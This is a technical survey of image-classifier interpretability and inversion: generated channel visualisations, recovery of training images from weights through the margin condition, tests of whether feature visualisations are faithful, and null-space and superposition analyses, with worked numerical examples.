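Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), in *ProDG*, used a more powerful generator, the text-to-image model FLUX, to make pictures for individual channels of a classifier. A channel often responds to several visual features at once, so they first rotate the channels into new directions. If h contains the features at one position and U is an orthogonal matrix, the new features are Uh. Multiplying the last layer's weights W by Uᵀ cancels the rotation:

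(WUᵀ)(Uh) = Wh

For example, with feature vector h = (3, 4) and W = (1, 2), the score is 11. A rotation with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) turns h into (5, 0) and W into (2.2, 0.4). The score is still 11, but the feature vector now has only one nonzero channel.

Borycki and colleagues measure this with purity. At the position where a channel is most active, purity is the channel's activation divided by the length of the vector of all channels there. In the example, the most active channel had a purity of 4/5 before the rotation and 1 after it. The method then works as follows:

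1. Generate images from the names of the classifier's classes. For each channel, choose the name whose images give the highest purity.
2. Keep the prompts fixed and adjust U to raise the average purity.
3. Keep U fixed and adjust the prompts, which are lists of numbers rather than words, to raise the purity further. Penalties keep the prompts near the original class names and make the images for one channel differ.
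4. Alternate between steps 2 and 3.

Every classifier kept exactly the same accuracy, for example 80.8% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The algebra guarantees this whatever the pictures look like, so the unchanged accuracy is no evidence that the pictures explain the classifier. The pictures for each channel were varied, but the measure used did not test whether they shared a recognisable feature.

In a user study, participants saw an ImageNet photograph and two sets of generated pictures. The prompts for one set started from the names of strongly activated classes, and the prompts for the other started from random class names. Participants chose the first set 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. They could have done this by matching objects. If the photograph shows a tortoise and one set of prompts started from "tortoise", FLUX will probably draw a tortoise regardless of which details the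 classifier uses.

ProDG needs no images from the user, but it relies on what FLUX learned from its own training data. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail for subjects the generator has not learned, and that specialised fields would need their own generators. This weakens the case for using it in medicine, which they give as a main application, because someone would first have to train a generator on medical images.

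### When the weights determine training images

Both kinds of generator produce images that the classifier classifies as intended or responds to. Recovering training images requires a closer link between the images and the weights, which is provided by a theorem about networks trained for a long time.

Suppose a network with two classes has an output Φ(θ; x) that is positive for one class and negative for the other, where θ contains all the weights. The label yᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on the class of training image xᵢ. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, training can lower the loss further by making the weights larger, which moves every output further from zero. The direction of θ can settle even as the weights keep growing.

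*Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* builds on proofs by Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) that describe this direction. It approaches a stationary point of the max-margin problem, which asks for the smallest weights that make yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) at least 1 for every training image. At such a point,

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

where ∇Φ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and no λᵢ is negative. The coefficient λᵢ is zero unless yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) is exactly 1, in which case the image is said to lie on the margin. In plain terms, the weights are a weighted sum of gradients at the training images closest to the decision boundary.

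For a linear classifier, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the image itself, so the weights are a weighted sum of training images. Suppose one class contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other contains (−3, −3). The smallest weights that meet the margin requirement are (1, 1), the sum of the first two images, which both have an output of 1. The third image has an output of −6, far from the margin, so its coefficient in the sum is zero.

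This example also shows why the weights may not identify the images. A single image (0.5, 0.5) with a coefficient of 2 gives the same weights and also lies on the margin. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) gives a related example of a very simple statistical model from which one could hope to recover only the number of training points and their sum.

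Larger networks provide more equations because the condition gives one equation for each weight. A fully connected network with CIFAR-10 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units has about 4.1 million weights. With 500 training images, there are about 1.5 million unknown pixel values and coefficients. Having more equations than unknowns makes recovery plausible but does not guarantee a unique solution.

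The theorem assumes a loss such as cross-entropy, training in infinitely small steps, and a network whose output is multiplied by a fixed power of c when all its weights are multiplied by c. Skip connections and most bias terms break the last assumption. The classifier satisfies the condition only for the training set as a whole, unlike an autoencoder that stores each image as an attractor.

### What researchers have recovered

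In 2022, Haim and colleagues searched for images and coefficients that together satisfied the condition. They used fully connected networks trained on 500 images to distinguish either odd from even MNIST digits or animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. They recovered dozens of training images, slightly noisy but easy to match with the originals. The best recoveries were of images on the margin, as the theory predicts. Recovery was harder with larger training sets and with convolutional networks.

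These networks trained for a million passes through the data and reached only 77.6% accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images. Haim and colleagues also used the real training images to pick the best recoveries from a very large number of candidates. The experiment shows that the information is in the weights, but an attacker would not have the original images to compare against.

*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the method to more classes and other losses. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, then applied it to transfer learning, a common way of building classifiers. A large pretrained encoder turns each photograph into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, and a small network learns to classify the embeddings. Oz and colleagues recovered embeddings from the small network's weights and turned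 them back into pictures by feature inversion.

Oz and colleagues trained classifiers on 100 photographs of food or wildlife, and most were more than 95% accurate on new photographs. Many of the recovered pictures clearly resembled particular training photographs. The table shows how many embeddings they recovered well in a two-class food task, meaning with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.75.

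| Hidden units | 10 training images | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 90 | 79 | 23 |
| 500 | 10 | 73 | 13 | 3 |
| 50 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Recovery was easier when the network had more weights per training image. The method worked poorly when the small network was linear, which is common in practice. Oz and colleagues report that recovery is also much worse without weight decay. They found that good candidates tend to cluster together, so they can be selected without the original images.

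The final picture also depends on how well the encoder can be inverted. To invert CLIP embeddings, Oz and colleagues used a pretrained diffusion model, which produced convincing pictures of the right class even when the recovery was poor. As with ProDG, the realism of these pictures comes largely from the generator.

*ImpMIA* (2025) describes recovery from weights as limited to at most a few thousand training examples and to simple, mostly fully connected models. It uses the margin condition for an easier task, identifying training images in a pool of candidates.

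### How much prior knowledge recovery needs

Refael and colleagues explain the alternative training sets they found in terms of merging and splitting images. In a two-layer network, two images of the same class that activate the same units can merge into a weighted average without violating the condition, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do in the linear example. One image can also split into two on opposite sides of it.

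They tested this by adding a constant to every pixel value in the CIFAR-10 training images without accounting for the shift in the search. With a shift of 0.5, the recovered images kept vague characteristics of a few originals. With a shift of 5, recovery failed completely, and the results resembled averages of several training images, as expected if images had merged. Knowing the range of pixel values made the difference between partial success and failure in this test.

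Refael and colleagues also argue that longer training makes recovery less reliable, because it brings the network closer to the exact condition, which allows images to split further apart. Haim and colleagues found the opposite in practice, as did Oz and colleagues. The findings are compatible because the theory concerns what the condition alone can guarantee, whereas the experiments tried many starting scales and judged the results against the true training images.

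*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) uses the change in the weights during training instead of only their final values, which requires knowing the starting weights. The method also assumes that all training images, as vectors, have the same known length, which is again prior knowledge about the data.

### A generator trained on the margin condition

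In *Generator Born from Classifier*, Yu and Wang (2023) combined the two approaches by training a generator to satisfy the margin condition. The generator must produce images on which training could have ended at the classifier's weights. A second network predicts the coefficients λ. They used a later version of the theorem that also covers bias terms, skip connections and normalisation layers, but tested only fully connected classifiers in their image experiments.

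In a two-dimensional test, a classifier learned from points on part of a circle, and its class regions extended far beyond those points. The generator's samples still gathered around the training points, although a generator trained only to get the right label from the classifier could have placed them anywhere in those regions.

With classifiers trained on 500 MNIST digits or 100 small images of celebrity faces, the generator produced recognisable digits and faces without using any images itself. A smoothness penalty helped remove noise from the pictures. Yu and Wang describe the aim as recovering the distribution of the training data. With so few training images, though, a generator could satisfy the condition by reproducing some of them, without being a general model of faces.

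### Class-typical and recovered images

In the linear example, class inversion and recovery give different results. Class inversion looks for the highest-scoring image of length 1, which is about (0.71, 0.71) and scores 1.41. This image is a mix of the two training images, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Recovery looks for the training images themselves, which score only 1 each.

Haim and colleagues saw the same difference in their networks. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, class inversion gave noisy or blurry representatives of each class, while the margin condition recovered individual training images. In a small test with 20 points in two dimensions, class inversion recovered 7 of them and the margin condition recovered all 20. They also looked for training images directly in the first-layer weights, but at most three or four of the 1,000 units resembled one.

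Recovered images are an unrepresentative sample of the training set, because they come from the margin, where images have the lowest scores for their own class. An oddly drawn seven is more likely to be recovered than a clear one. Recovered images show which examples helped to determine the decision boundary, but not necessarily which features the classifier relies on for most images.

A realistic picture counts as a recovered training image only if it matches one training image in details that other images of the class do not share. Refael and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which attempts at recovery produced plausible images not in the training set. An attacker without the originals would struggle to tell these from real recoveries.

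## Tests of whether a visualisation is faithful

A picture of what a unit responds to is faithful if it shows what drives the network on ordinary images, which even a clear picture may not do. Someone who has the training set can check a recovered training image against the original, but this kind of picture has no original, so researchers need other tests.

A visualisation can excite a unit through a combination of hidden activations that ordinary images never produce. Suppose a "cat" logit is the sum of four hidden activations. A typical photograph of a cat produces the activations (3, 3, 0, 0), for a logit of 6. A search for the highest logit might end at an image that produces (0, 0, 5, 5), for a logit of 10. That image has a higher logit than the photograph, but its features play no part in how the network recognises real cats.

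The picture's appearance may also come from the prior. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes this objection to hand-designed priors in general, including those of MACO and *VITAL*. Removing the prior does not help, because an unconstrained search produces images even less like ordinary ones.

### Activations of synthetic and natural images

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested in *Don't trust your eyes* whether a network processes synthetic class images differently from photographs. They used the method of Olah and colleagues to make images for the last layer of GoogLeNet, where each unit represents a known class. A good synthetic image of a cat should activate much the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat, because both should contain features such as paws.

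Geirhos and colleagues measured this in each layer with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the activations within each image and correlates the ranks. In the example above, a second cat photograph with the activations (4, 2, 0, 0) has a correlation of 0.94 with the first, and the synthetic image has a correlation of −1 with the first. They rescaled their results so that pairs of photographs from the same class average 1 and pairs from different classes average 0.

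In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the rescaled similarity between synthetic images and photographs of the same class was close to 0, meaning that a synthetic cat was about as similar to a real cat as a pizza is. The similarity rose in the last third. Part of this rise is unavoidable, because the search increases the same logit that the photographs do. Other measures of similarity gave the same result.

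Some mismatch in the early layers is harmless, since a picture can have odd colours or edges and still show the right parts. Mismatch in the middle layers is more of a problem, because they respond to larger patterns and parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion is broader than their experiment, which covers one method and one network. They also point out that passing the test would not prove a method trustworthy, although failing it is evidence against the method.

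They advise using visualisations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and combining them with real images. They also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead, so they advise auditors not to rely on visualisations of a network that someone else trained.

### What a highest-scoring image can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also studied what a perfect search could reveal about a unit. Let f be the function that gives the unit's activation, between 0 and 1, for every image. The search finds the images with the lowest and highest activations and reports both values. Someone who understands the unit from these results should be able to predict f for a new image. With no other knowledge of f, the safest prediction for every new image is the midpoint of the two values, which is wrong by at most half the range between them.

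A mathematical proof shows that, for any visualisation and any rule for predicting activations from it, some neural network has that same visualisation but makes the rule wrong by at least half the activation range on some image. The reader cannot even be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value. This holds even if the reader knows that the function never decreases as its inputs increase. Full guarantees exist only for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input.

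Images that minimise and maximise a function may not show which pixels matter most to it, even if the function is linear and has only two pixels. If each pixel can range from 0 to 1, the functions 0.99x₁ + 0.01x₂ and 0.01x₁ + 0.99x₂ both have their lowest value, 0, at (0, 0) and their highest value, 1, at (1, 1). Their visualisations are therefore identical, although the first function depends mostly on x₁ and the second mostly on x₂. For the image (1, 0), the first gives 0.99 and the second 0.01.

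Limiting the length of the image vector instead of the pixel values would reveal the weights, as with the earlier two-pixel classifier. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that regularisation could make linear functions predictable in this way. Deep networks have no such simple remedy, because the image that maximises the score need not determine the score far from that maximum.

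The theorem concerns the worst case. A mistake on any image counts, including pure noise, and any network that is optimal for some data, however strange, counts as trained. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show how often visualisations of real classifiers mislead. Geirhos and colleagues also note that their argument extends to the photographs that activate a unit most. *Probing the Probes* credits Fong and Vedaldi with a partial remedy, which is to show images from several levels of activation instead of only the extremes.

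Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, reply that test sets have the same weakness, because two networks can agree on every test image and still differ on a new one. This is a fair answer to the theorem, as long as nobody treats a visualisation as proof.

### Prototype Generation

Tagade and Rumbelow answer the comparison of activations with a new search method. They define a prototype as an image that maximises a class's logit while keeping the network's activations close to those for natural images. The method works as follows:

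1. Start from random pixel values and adjust them until the network gives every class roughly the same probability.
2. Randomly scale, rotate and shift the image.
3. Compute the loss, which is minus the class logit plus a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels.
4. Update the pixels directly, without describing the image by waves, and return to step 2.

The search takes 512 steps, and its loss does not compare activations with those of natural images. That comparison is used only to choose the transformations. Tagade and Rumbelow tried 125 combinations for the "goldfish" class in a ResNet-18 and kept the one whose activations correlated best with the average for 100 goldfish photographs from the training set. The chosen combination scales the image by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3, rotates it by up to 180 degrees and shifts it by up to half its width, which is far more than Olah and colleagues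 used. The method is data-independent, as Tagade and Rumbelow call it, only after someone has used photographs to choose the settings.

They then made prototypes for 11 other classes. The table shows the Spearman correlation, averaged over all layers, between the activations for each kind of image and the average activations for 100 photographs of the class.

| | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
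| Prototypes | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

For three classes in the ResNet-18, they also show images made with the older method. These scored between 0.22 and 0.33, below the average for photographs of other classes, while the prototypes scored between 0.53 and 0.61. This reproduces the failure that Geirhos and colleagues found and shows that a different search can avoid it.

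The prototypes' higher scores than real photographs are less impressive because comparing images with an average favours those that mix features. If half the photographs of a class give the activations (2, 0) and the other half give (0, 2), the average is (1, 1). A synthetic image with those average activations matches perfectly, although no photograph has that combination. Geirhos and colleagues compared images with other individual images, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

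The prototypes also suggested two hypotheses about the ResNet-18, which Tagade and Rumbelow tested on photographs:

- The prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a lighter-skinned face. They predicted that the network would recognise gowns less well on darker-skinned people. Its accuracy was 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people.
- The prototype for "mortarboard", the square academic cap, showed a much fainter face. They predicted that the network would mistake a mortarboard for a gown if a face was also in the picture. Accuracy was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25.

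The gown result is uncertain. Tagade and Rumbelow report collecting 50 photographs for each group, which gives the difference of 12.5 percentage points a standard error of about 9 points. An accuracy of 72.5% is impossible with exactly 50 photographs, so the groups may have been smaller. Tagade and Rumbelow did find that lighter-skinned people were over-represented in the training images. The mortarboard effect is larger, but they do not say how many photographs they used to measure it.

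Prototype Generation answers part of the objection by showing that synthetic class images need not produce unnatural activations, at least on average. The similarity test can expose bad methods but cannot show that the prototypes are faithful, and Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that they do not address deliberately altered networks. The two predictions are better evidence because they concern the network's behaviour on real photographs. But they do not show how often a prototype suggests something false, and someone familiar with graduation photographs might have guessed the mortarboard result without one. A proper test needs to compare the predictions of people who have seen the visualisation with those of people who have not.

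### What people can predict from a visualisation

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for channels of GoogLeNet. Participants chose which of two photographs strongly activated a channel, using reference images that activated the channel most and least. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with the method of Olah and colleagues.

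The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references, they did little better than the 50% expected by chance. They were also more confident with photographs and answered almost four seconds faster. In another experiment with 23 people, the scores were 72% with synthetic references and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels chosen for their clear visualisations gave only slightly higher scores than randomly chosen ones.

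The synthetic images contain useful information, but photographs found by a simple search through a collection contain more. Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too, but Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of a visualisation is to explain how units behave on natural inputs.

Participants may also succeed without understanding the feature. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar task in which the images that activate a unit least make it obvious that the unit does not detect corn, so a participant can reject the picture of corn without knowing what the unit does detect. The paper proposes replacing the most activating references with uninformative images. If the task measures only understanding, people should then score 50%. The concern seems relevant to the earlier study, where three participants said that the least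 activating images were important to their decisions.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) introduced a task that is harder to solve by simple matching. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a different part covered by a square in the average colour of the pixels beneath it. One square was placed where it reduced the unit's activation most, the other where it reduced it least, and participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Synthetic images should have an advantage over photographs here, because they might show a dog's eye alone, whereas photographs usually show it together with the face.

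The study involved 323 crowdworkers. In the main test, each of five groups of 50 saw a different kind of reference image, or none:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture, or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

The synthetic images helped, but no more than the alternatives. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered would have been correct 63% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers, so the crowdworkers' low scores are not explained by carelessness.

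These low scores show that synthetic images lack the causal advantage their supporters expected, though this need not apply to every method, since MACO later did better on a similar task. The scores do not show that the images are unfaithful, because photographs, which pass the activation test automatically, helped no more than the synthetic images did. Many units may respond to something that people cannot easily identify from any set of pictures, and a fixed-size square may not cover the important part precisely.

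### VITAL: matching real feature distributions

*VITAL*, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, makes similarity to real activations the goal of the search. For a class image, it proceeds as follows:

1. Pick 50 training images of the class at random and record the activations of each channel in several layers.
2. For each channel, sort the activations of each image from lowest to highest, then average the 50 sorted lists position by position.
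3. Give each activation of the synthetic image a target. Its lowest activation gets the lowest value in the averaged list, its next lowest gets the next value, and so on.
4. Change the pixels to reduce the squared differences from these targets, then repeat from step 3.

If a channel has the activations (5, 1, 3, 2) at four positions and the averaged list is (0, 2, 4, 6), the targets are (6, 0, 4, 2), so the strongest activation stays in the first position. The targets therefore control how strong a feature should be and how much of the image it should cover, but not where it should appear. This discourages a picture full of repeated eyes, which would have too many high activations. It may also explain why the method struggles with complicated scenes, such as "ambulance" and "vacuum cleaner".

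Batch-norm statistics also summarise real activations, but only as a mean and a variance for the whole training set. *VITAL* keeps the full distribution for one class, so it needs labelled images of that class and is not data-free.

The table compares class images from a ResNet-50. FID, where lower is better, uses that network's own features.

| Method | ResNet-50 recognises the class | CLIP recognises the class | FID |
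|---|---|---|---|
| *VITAL* | 99.9% | 66.6% | 58.8 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 35.8 |
| Plug-In Inversion | 100% | 17.5% | 241.5 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 360.7 |
| Fourier method of Olah and colleagues | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422.4 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |

CLIP's result is the most informative because the search did not use CLIP. CLIP recognised *VITAL*'s images almost as often as real photographs, but some of this success must come from the reference images. In the supplement to *VITAL*, CLIP's accuracy fell to as low as 47.3% when the researchers corrupted the references. The ResNet-50 still recognised more than 99% of the images, so a classifier's accuracy on its own visualisations is evidently a poor check on their quality.

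A more serious limitation is that the objective for class images does not include the class logit, so the search reproduces whatever features usually accompany the class, whether or not the classifier uses them to identify it. If most photographs of boats contain water and some channels respond to water, the synthetic image of a boat should contain water too.

For units inside the network, *VITAL* addresses this by weighting each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit under study. Grass that often appears behind a bird then has little influence on the picture for a unit that detects beaks. When the researchers also applied the weighting to class images, the picture for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, showed mainly the cap and lost other parts that help people recognise a mushroom. The supplement describes a trade-off between making class images easy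 for people to interpret and making them faithful to the classifier's reasoning. The published class images were made without the weighting, which favours ease of interpretation.

A study with 58 people found that *VITAL*'s images are easier to interpret than those of other methods. Participants rated how well class images matched a class name and how well images for inner units matched the photographs that activated those units most. They also described class images in their own words, and their descriptions of *VITAL*'s images were closest to the true class name. These descriptions are the strongest result, because participants had no hint of the answer. The comparison with photographs is partly circular, since *VITAL* builds its images for inner units to match such photographs. None of the three tasks tested whether people could predict the network's behaviour, but *VITAL* also did best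 in a further test modelled on the earlier prediction studies.

The same research group in Saarbrücken announced a different approach in November 2026. According to idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026), the group's new model divides an image into patches and translates the network's internal values for each patch into named concepts. The model explains the network's response to an existing image, so it does not change the evidence on synthetic images.

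### Random weights as a control

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one of the same architecture helps separate what the network has learned from what the architecture and the search contribute. If the same search produces an equally good picture with the untrained network's random weights, the picture's quality is not evidence of learning.

*A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* applied this control to feature inversion with VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier. The untrained network gave better reconstructions than the trained one. For one deep layer, 100 steps of optimisation with random weights gave a better result than 2,000 steps with trained weights. Inversion rarely recovered even the outlines of objects from the trained network's last pooling layer.

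For the main version of the untrained network, the researchers sampled several sets of weights for each layer and kept the set that best reconstructed a picture of a monkey. Purely random weights, without this selection, also gave smaller reconstruction errors than the trained network.

Training can make reconstruction worse by making a layer's outputs redundant. For a two-pixel image, a layer with the random weights (1, 2) and (2, −1) gives two independent measurements, which determine both pixel values. If training specialises the layer to the one direction that matters for the task, changing the weights to (3, 4) and (6, 8), the second output is always twice the first, so infinitely many images produce the same output.

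A sharp feature inversion is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned good features, and a blurred one can be a sign of learning. For class inversion, the control can show only what the architecture and the search add, because a recognisable object, such as a goldfish, must come from the training of the classifier or of a generator used as the prior.

### How much each layer preserves

Replacing all the weights at once does not show which layers lose information. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, studied one convolutional layer at a time. They took small patches of the layer's input, passed them through the layer, and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patches from its output. Their measure of recoverability, computed on patches that the decoder had not seen, is

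R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches)

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the decoder does no better than predicting the average patch. They then gave the layer random weights, fitted a new decoder, and compared the results. The earlier layers kept their trained weights, so both versions of the layer received the same patches.

In 10 of 13 trained networks, the trained layers preserved less than the random ones on average. The mean difference ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Spiridonov and colleagues treat effects below about 0.01 as within the uncertainty caused by the choice of decoder, so three of the ten negative averages are too small to interpret. Training therefore does not always make a layer discard more of its input, although the VGG-19 result might suggest that it does.

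To find what causes the differences, they copied one property of the trained weights at a time into a random layer. Copying the trained directions from the singular value decomposition raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 networks. Copying the trained strengths lowered it in all 13, as did copying how often each channel was active. These effects can nearly cancel, so a small overall difference does not mean that training left the layer unchanged. In ResNet-50, the directions added 0.035, the strengths subtracted 0.021 and the activity levels subtracted 0.022, while the overall difference between trained and random layers was −0.003. The three effects need not add up exactly because each comes from a separate experiment.

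The best predictor of recoverability was how much a layer has to compress its input. Spiridonov and colleagues measured this compression ratio as the number of principal components needed to explain 98% of the variance in the patches, divided by the number of output channels. Four layers of ResNet-50 with identical dimensions had compression ratios of 3.5, 6.8, 6.9 and 7.6, and recoverabilities of 0.85, 0.52, 0.52 and 0.38 respectively. The layer with the least varied input therefore had the highest recoverability.

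The input to a layer also depends on what the earlier layers have learned. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, recoverability was 0.98 after training on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but 0.75 after training on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. For ResNet-18 the figures were 0.93 and 0.49. Averaged over all layers, the gap between the two datasets was almost the same when the layer under study had random weights, so the gap came mainly from the patches each layer received.

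## Invariances and mixed features that one image leaves out

A visualisation can pass the activation tests and still be incomplete, because it is a single image and many other images produce the same response, including some that look nothing like it.

Suppose a class logit is the larger of 2s and t, where s is the share of the image covered in stripes and t the share covered in spots. Maximising the logit produces a fully striped image with a logit of 2. A photograph covered in spots still gets a logit of 1, which may be enough to beat every other class. If the logit were 2s alone and spots had no effect, maximising it would produce the same striped image, so the lack of spots in that image is no evidence that the classifier ignores them.

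The number of images that share a response also depends on which response the researcher holds fixed. Far more images share a predicted class than share all 1,000 logits, and fewer still share the activations in the layer before. Changing the background might alter hundreds of logits without changing the predicted class, so a network's predicted class can be invariant to the background even though its logits are not.

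### Several images that have to differ

One way to see more of the set is to search for several images at once and reward them for being different. The search then maximises

Σ a(xᵢ) − λ Σ sim(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where a is the activation of the chosen unit, the second sum runs over all pairs of images, and sim measures how alike two images are. Olah and colleagues used such a term in 2017. For each image they computed a table of products, Gₖₗ = Σ Fₖ(p)Fₗ(p), where Fₖ(p) is the activation of channel k at position p and the sum runs over all positions. The table records which channels are active together but not where. They took the cosine similarity of two images' tables as sim, so moving an eye from left to right would hardly count as a difference.

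For one unit, the ordinary search produced an image like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur texture. The photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

In 2018, Santiago Cadena and others used the same idea to find invariances in VGG-19. Even in early layers, some units responded almost equally to a striped pattern wherever its light and dark bands fell, while others still responded when their preferred pattern was locally distorted.

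These searches need no training images, but they will miss any invariance that the researcher's chosen similarity measure does not capture. A high λ can also force irrelevant details into the images to make them differ. It therefore helps to check each image's activation separately and to look for photographs that share whatever the images have in common.

### What the last layer ignores

Diverse images are only samples from the set of equivalent inputs. *Make it SING* (CVPR 2026) uses the last layer, the one part of a classifier where linear algebra gives an exact description. This layer multiplies a feature vector f by a weight matrix W and adds a constant to get the logits. Any change δ to f with Wδ = 0 leaves every logit the same, and these changes make up the null space of W. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 logits, so its null space has at least 1,048 dimensions. For VGG-16, with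 4,096 features, the minimum is 3,096.

A change to 2,048 internal numbers has no obvious meaning, so the method translates it into CLIP's shared space of images and text:

1. Fit a linear map T that turns the classifier's features for a photograph into CLIP's image vector for it.
2. Take the features f of one photograph and add a change δ from the null space.
3. Measure the angle between T(f) and T(f + δ), and compare the vectors with those of text prompts to describe the change in words.
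4. Give both vectors to UnCLIP, a generator that turns CLIP vectors into pictures, using the same starting noise each time.

On 2,000 ImageNet photographs from 16 classes, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with CLIP's own vectors. Three non-linear translators did only slightly better, at about 0.90. In an illustrated example, pictures less than about 10 degrees apart looked almost the same, while those further apart differed visibly in pose or shape.

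A cosine of 0.89 corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees, so a typical translation error is larger than a visible change. Comparing two translations removes some of this error, because much of it affects both. In another check, the researchers trained new classifiers on the features before and after translation, and the accuracies correlated at 0.972 across networks. That check used the features that strongly affect the logits, so it is weaker evidence that translation works for the null space.

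The study covers 13 classifiers, from VGG-16 (71.6% accuracy on ImageNet) to the vision transformer EVA-02-L (89.9%). Null-space changes left the logits almost unaltered, as the algebra predicts, while random changes of the same length shifted them noticeably. In the generated pictures, null-space changes also preserved the overall class, and random changes were more noticeable.

The classifier may not treat the generated pictures as equivalent. ResNet-50's features are averages of non-negative activations, so no image can produce a negative feature, but f + δ can contain negative numbers. The generator may also add or lose details. Running each generated picture back through the classifier would show whether its logits match.

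Comparing networks by their null spaces also needs care. A transformer with 1,024 features and 1,000 logits may have an exact null space of only 24 dimensions. *Make it SING* uses an approximate null space, where Wδ is only close to zero, so the result depends on how close to zero Wδ must be. The method is also far from data-free, because it needs photographs to fit T and its version of UnCLIP was trained on the captioned-image collections COYO-100M and CC15M.

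### Sampling inputs with the same features

The last layer is only one of the places where a network loses information. *Inverting Neural Networks*, the 2026 paper that samples from each layer's "rejected signal space", deals with the others by working backwards. For a linear layer with weights W and output y, every possible input has the form

x = W⁺y + (I − W⁺W)r

Here W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which gives the shortest input that produces y, and r is any vector. The second term removes from r everything that would affect the output. Drawing r at random therefore gives a random input with the same output. Repeating this for each earlier layer eventually gives pixel values.

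x must also be something the previous layer could have produced. If W = (1, 1) and y = 2, the formula gives (1 + t, 1 − t) for any t. But if the previous layer sets negative values to zero, t must be between −1 and 1, because any other t gives a negative value, as in (4, −2). With thousands of units, most unconstrained samples will have a negative value somewhere, and a sampler has to correct or reject those samples.

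This kind of sampling needs no photographs or pretrained generator, but most of the images it could return are noise. Finding natural-looking images in the set still requires a prior, which determines which part of the set the researcher sees.

### Detail that survives in the logits

Logits can retain image details that the classification does not need. Teterwak and colleagues saw this when they reconstructed photographs with a generator that follows BigGAN's design but takes a classifier's logits instead of a class label. With a robust classifier, the reconstructions kept enough local detail and overall structure to pass for the original at a quick glance.

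The logits can hold so much because there are 1,000 of them. Two photographs of a fox may both have "fox" as the highest logit, but one taken by a lake will probably have a higher logit for "lakeside". The logits are therefore not invariant to the setting, and a generator can use such differences to place the fox in the right one.

Because the generator learned from ImageNet, it can also add details that usually go with a class. To test whether a detail came through the logits, a researcher can change it in the original photograph and see whether the reconstruction changes too. Even if it does, the classifier may not use that detail to choose the class. A reconstruction can therefore have a detailed background when the class image has a plain one, because the reconstruction draws on all the logits, while the class image shows what raises a single logit.

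### Units that respond to unrelated things

The diverse images produced by Olah and colleagues also showed that one unit in GoogLeNet (or InceptionV1) responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call units that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. A single picture of this unit might show only a cat, with no sign that the unit also responds to cars.

The leading explanation has been superposition. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* (2023) describes this as the hypothesis that natural images contain more interpretable features than a network has neurons, so the network represents features as overlapping directions. The paper checked an automated measure of interpretability against human judgements, then used it to search convolutional networks for directions more meaningful than single neurons.

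Suppose two units represent three features, with cats as the direction (1, 0), birds as (0, 1) and cars as (0.7, 0.7). A later layer takes the inner product of the activations with each direction and counts a feature as present if the result is above 0.8. A cat scores 1 for "cat" and 0.7 for "car", so the layer detects only a cat. A car scores 0.98 for "car" and 0.7 for each of the others, so it detects only a car. But a cat and a bird together give (1, 1), which scores 1.4 for "car", so the layer wrongly detects a car too. The arrangement works as long as cats and birds rarely appear together.

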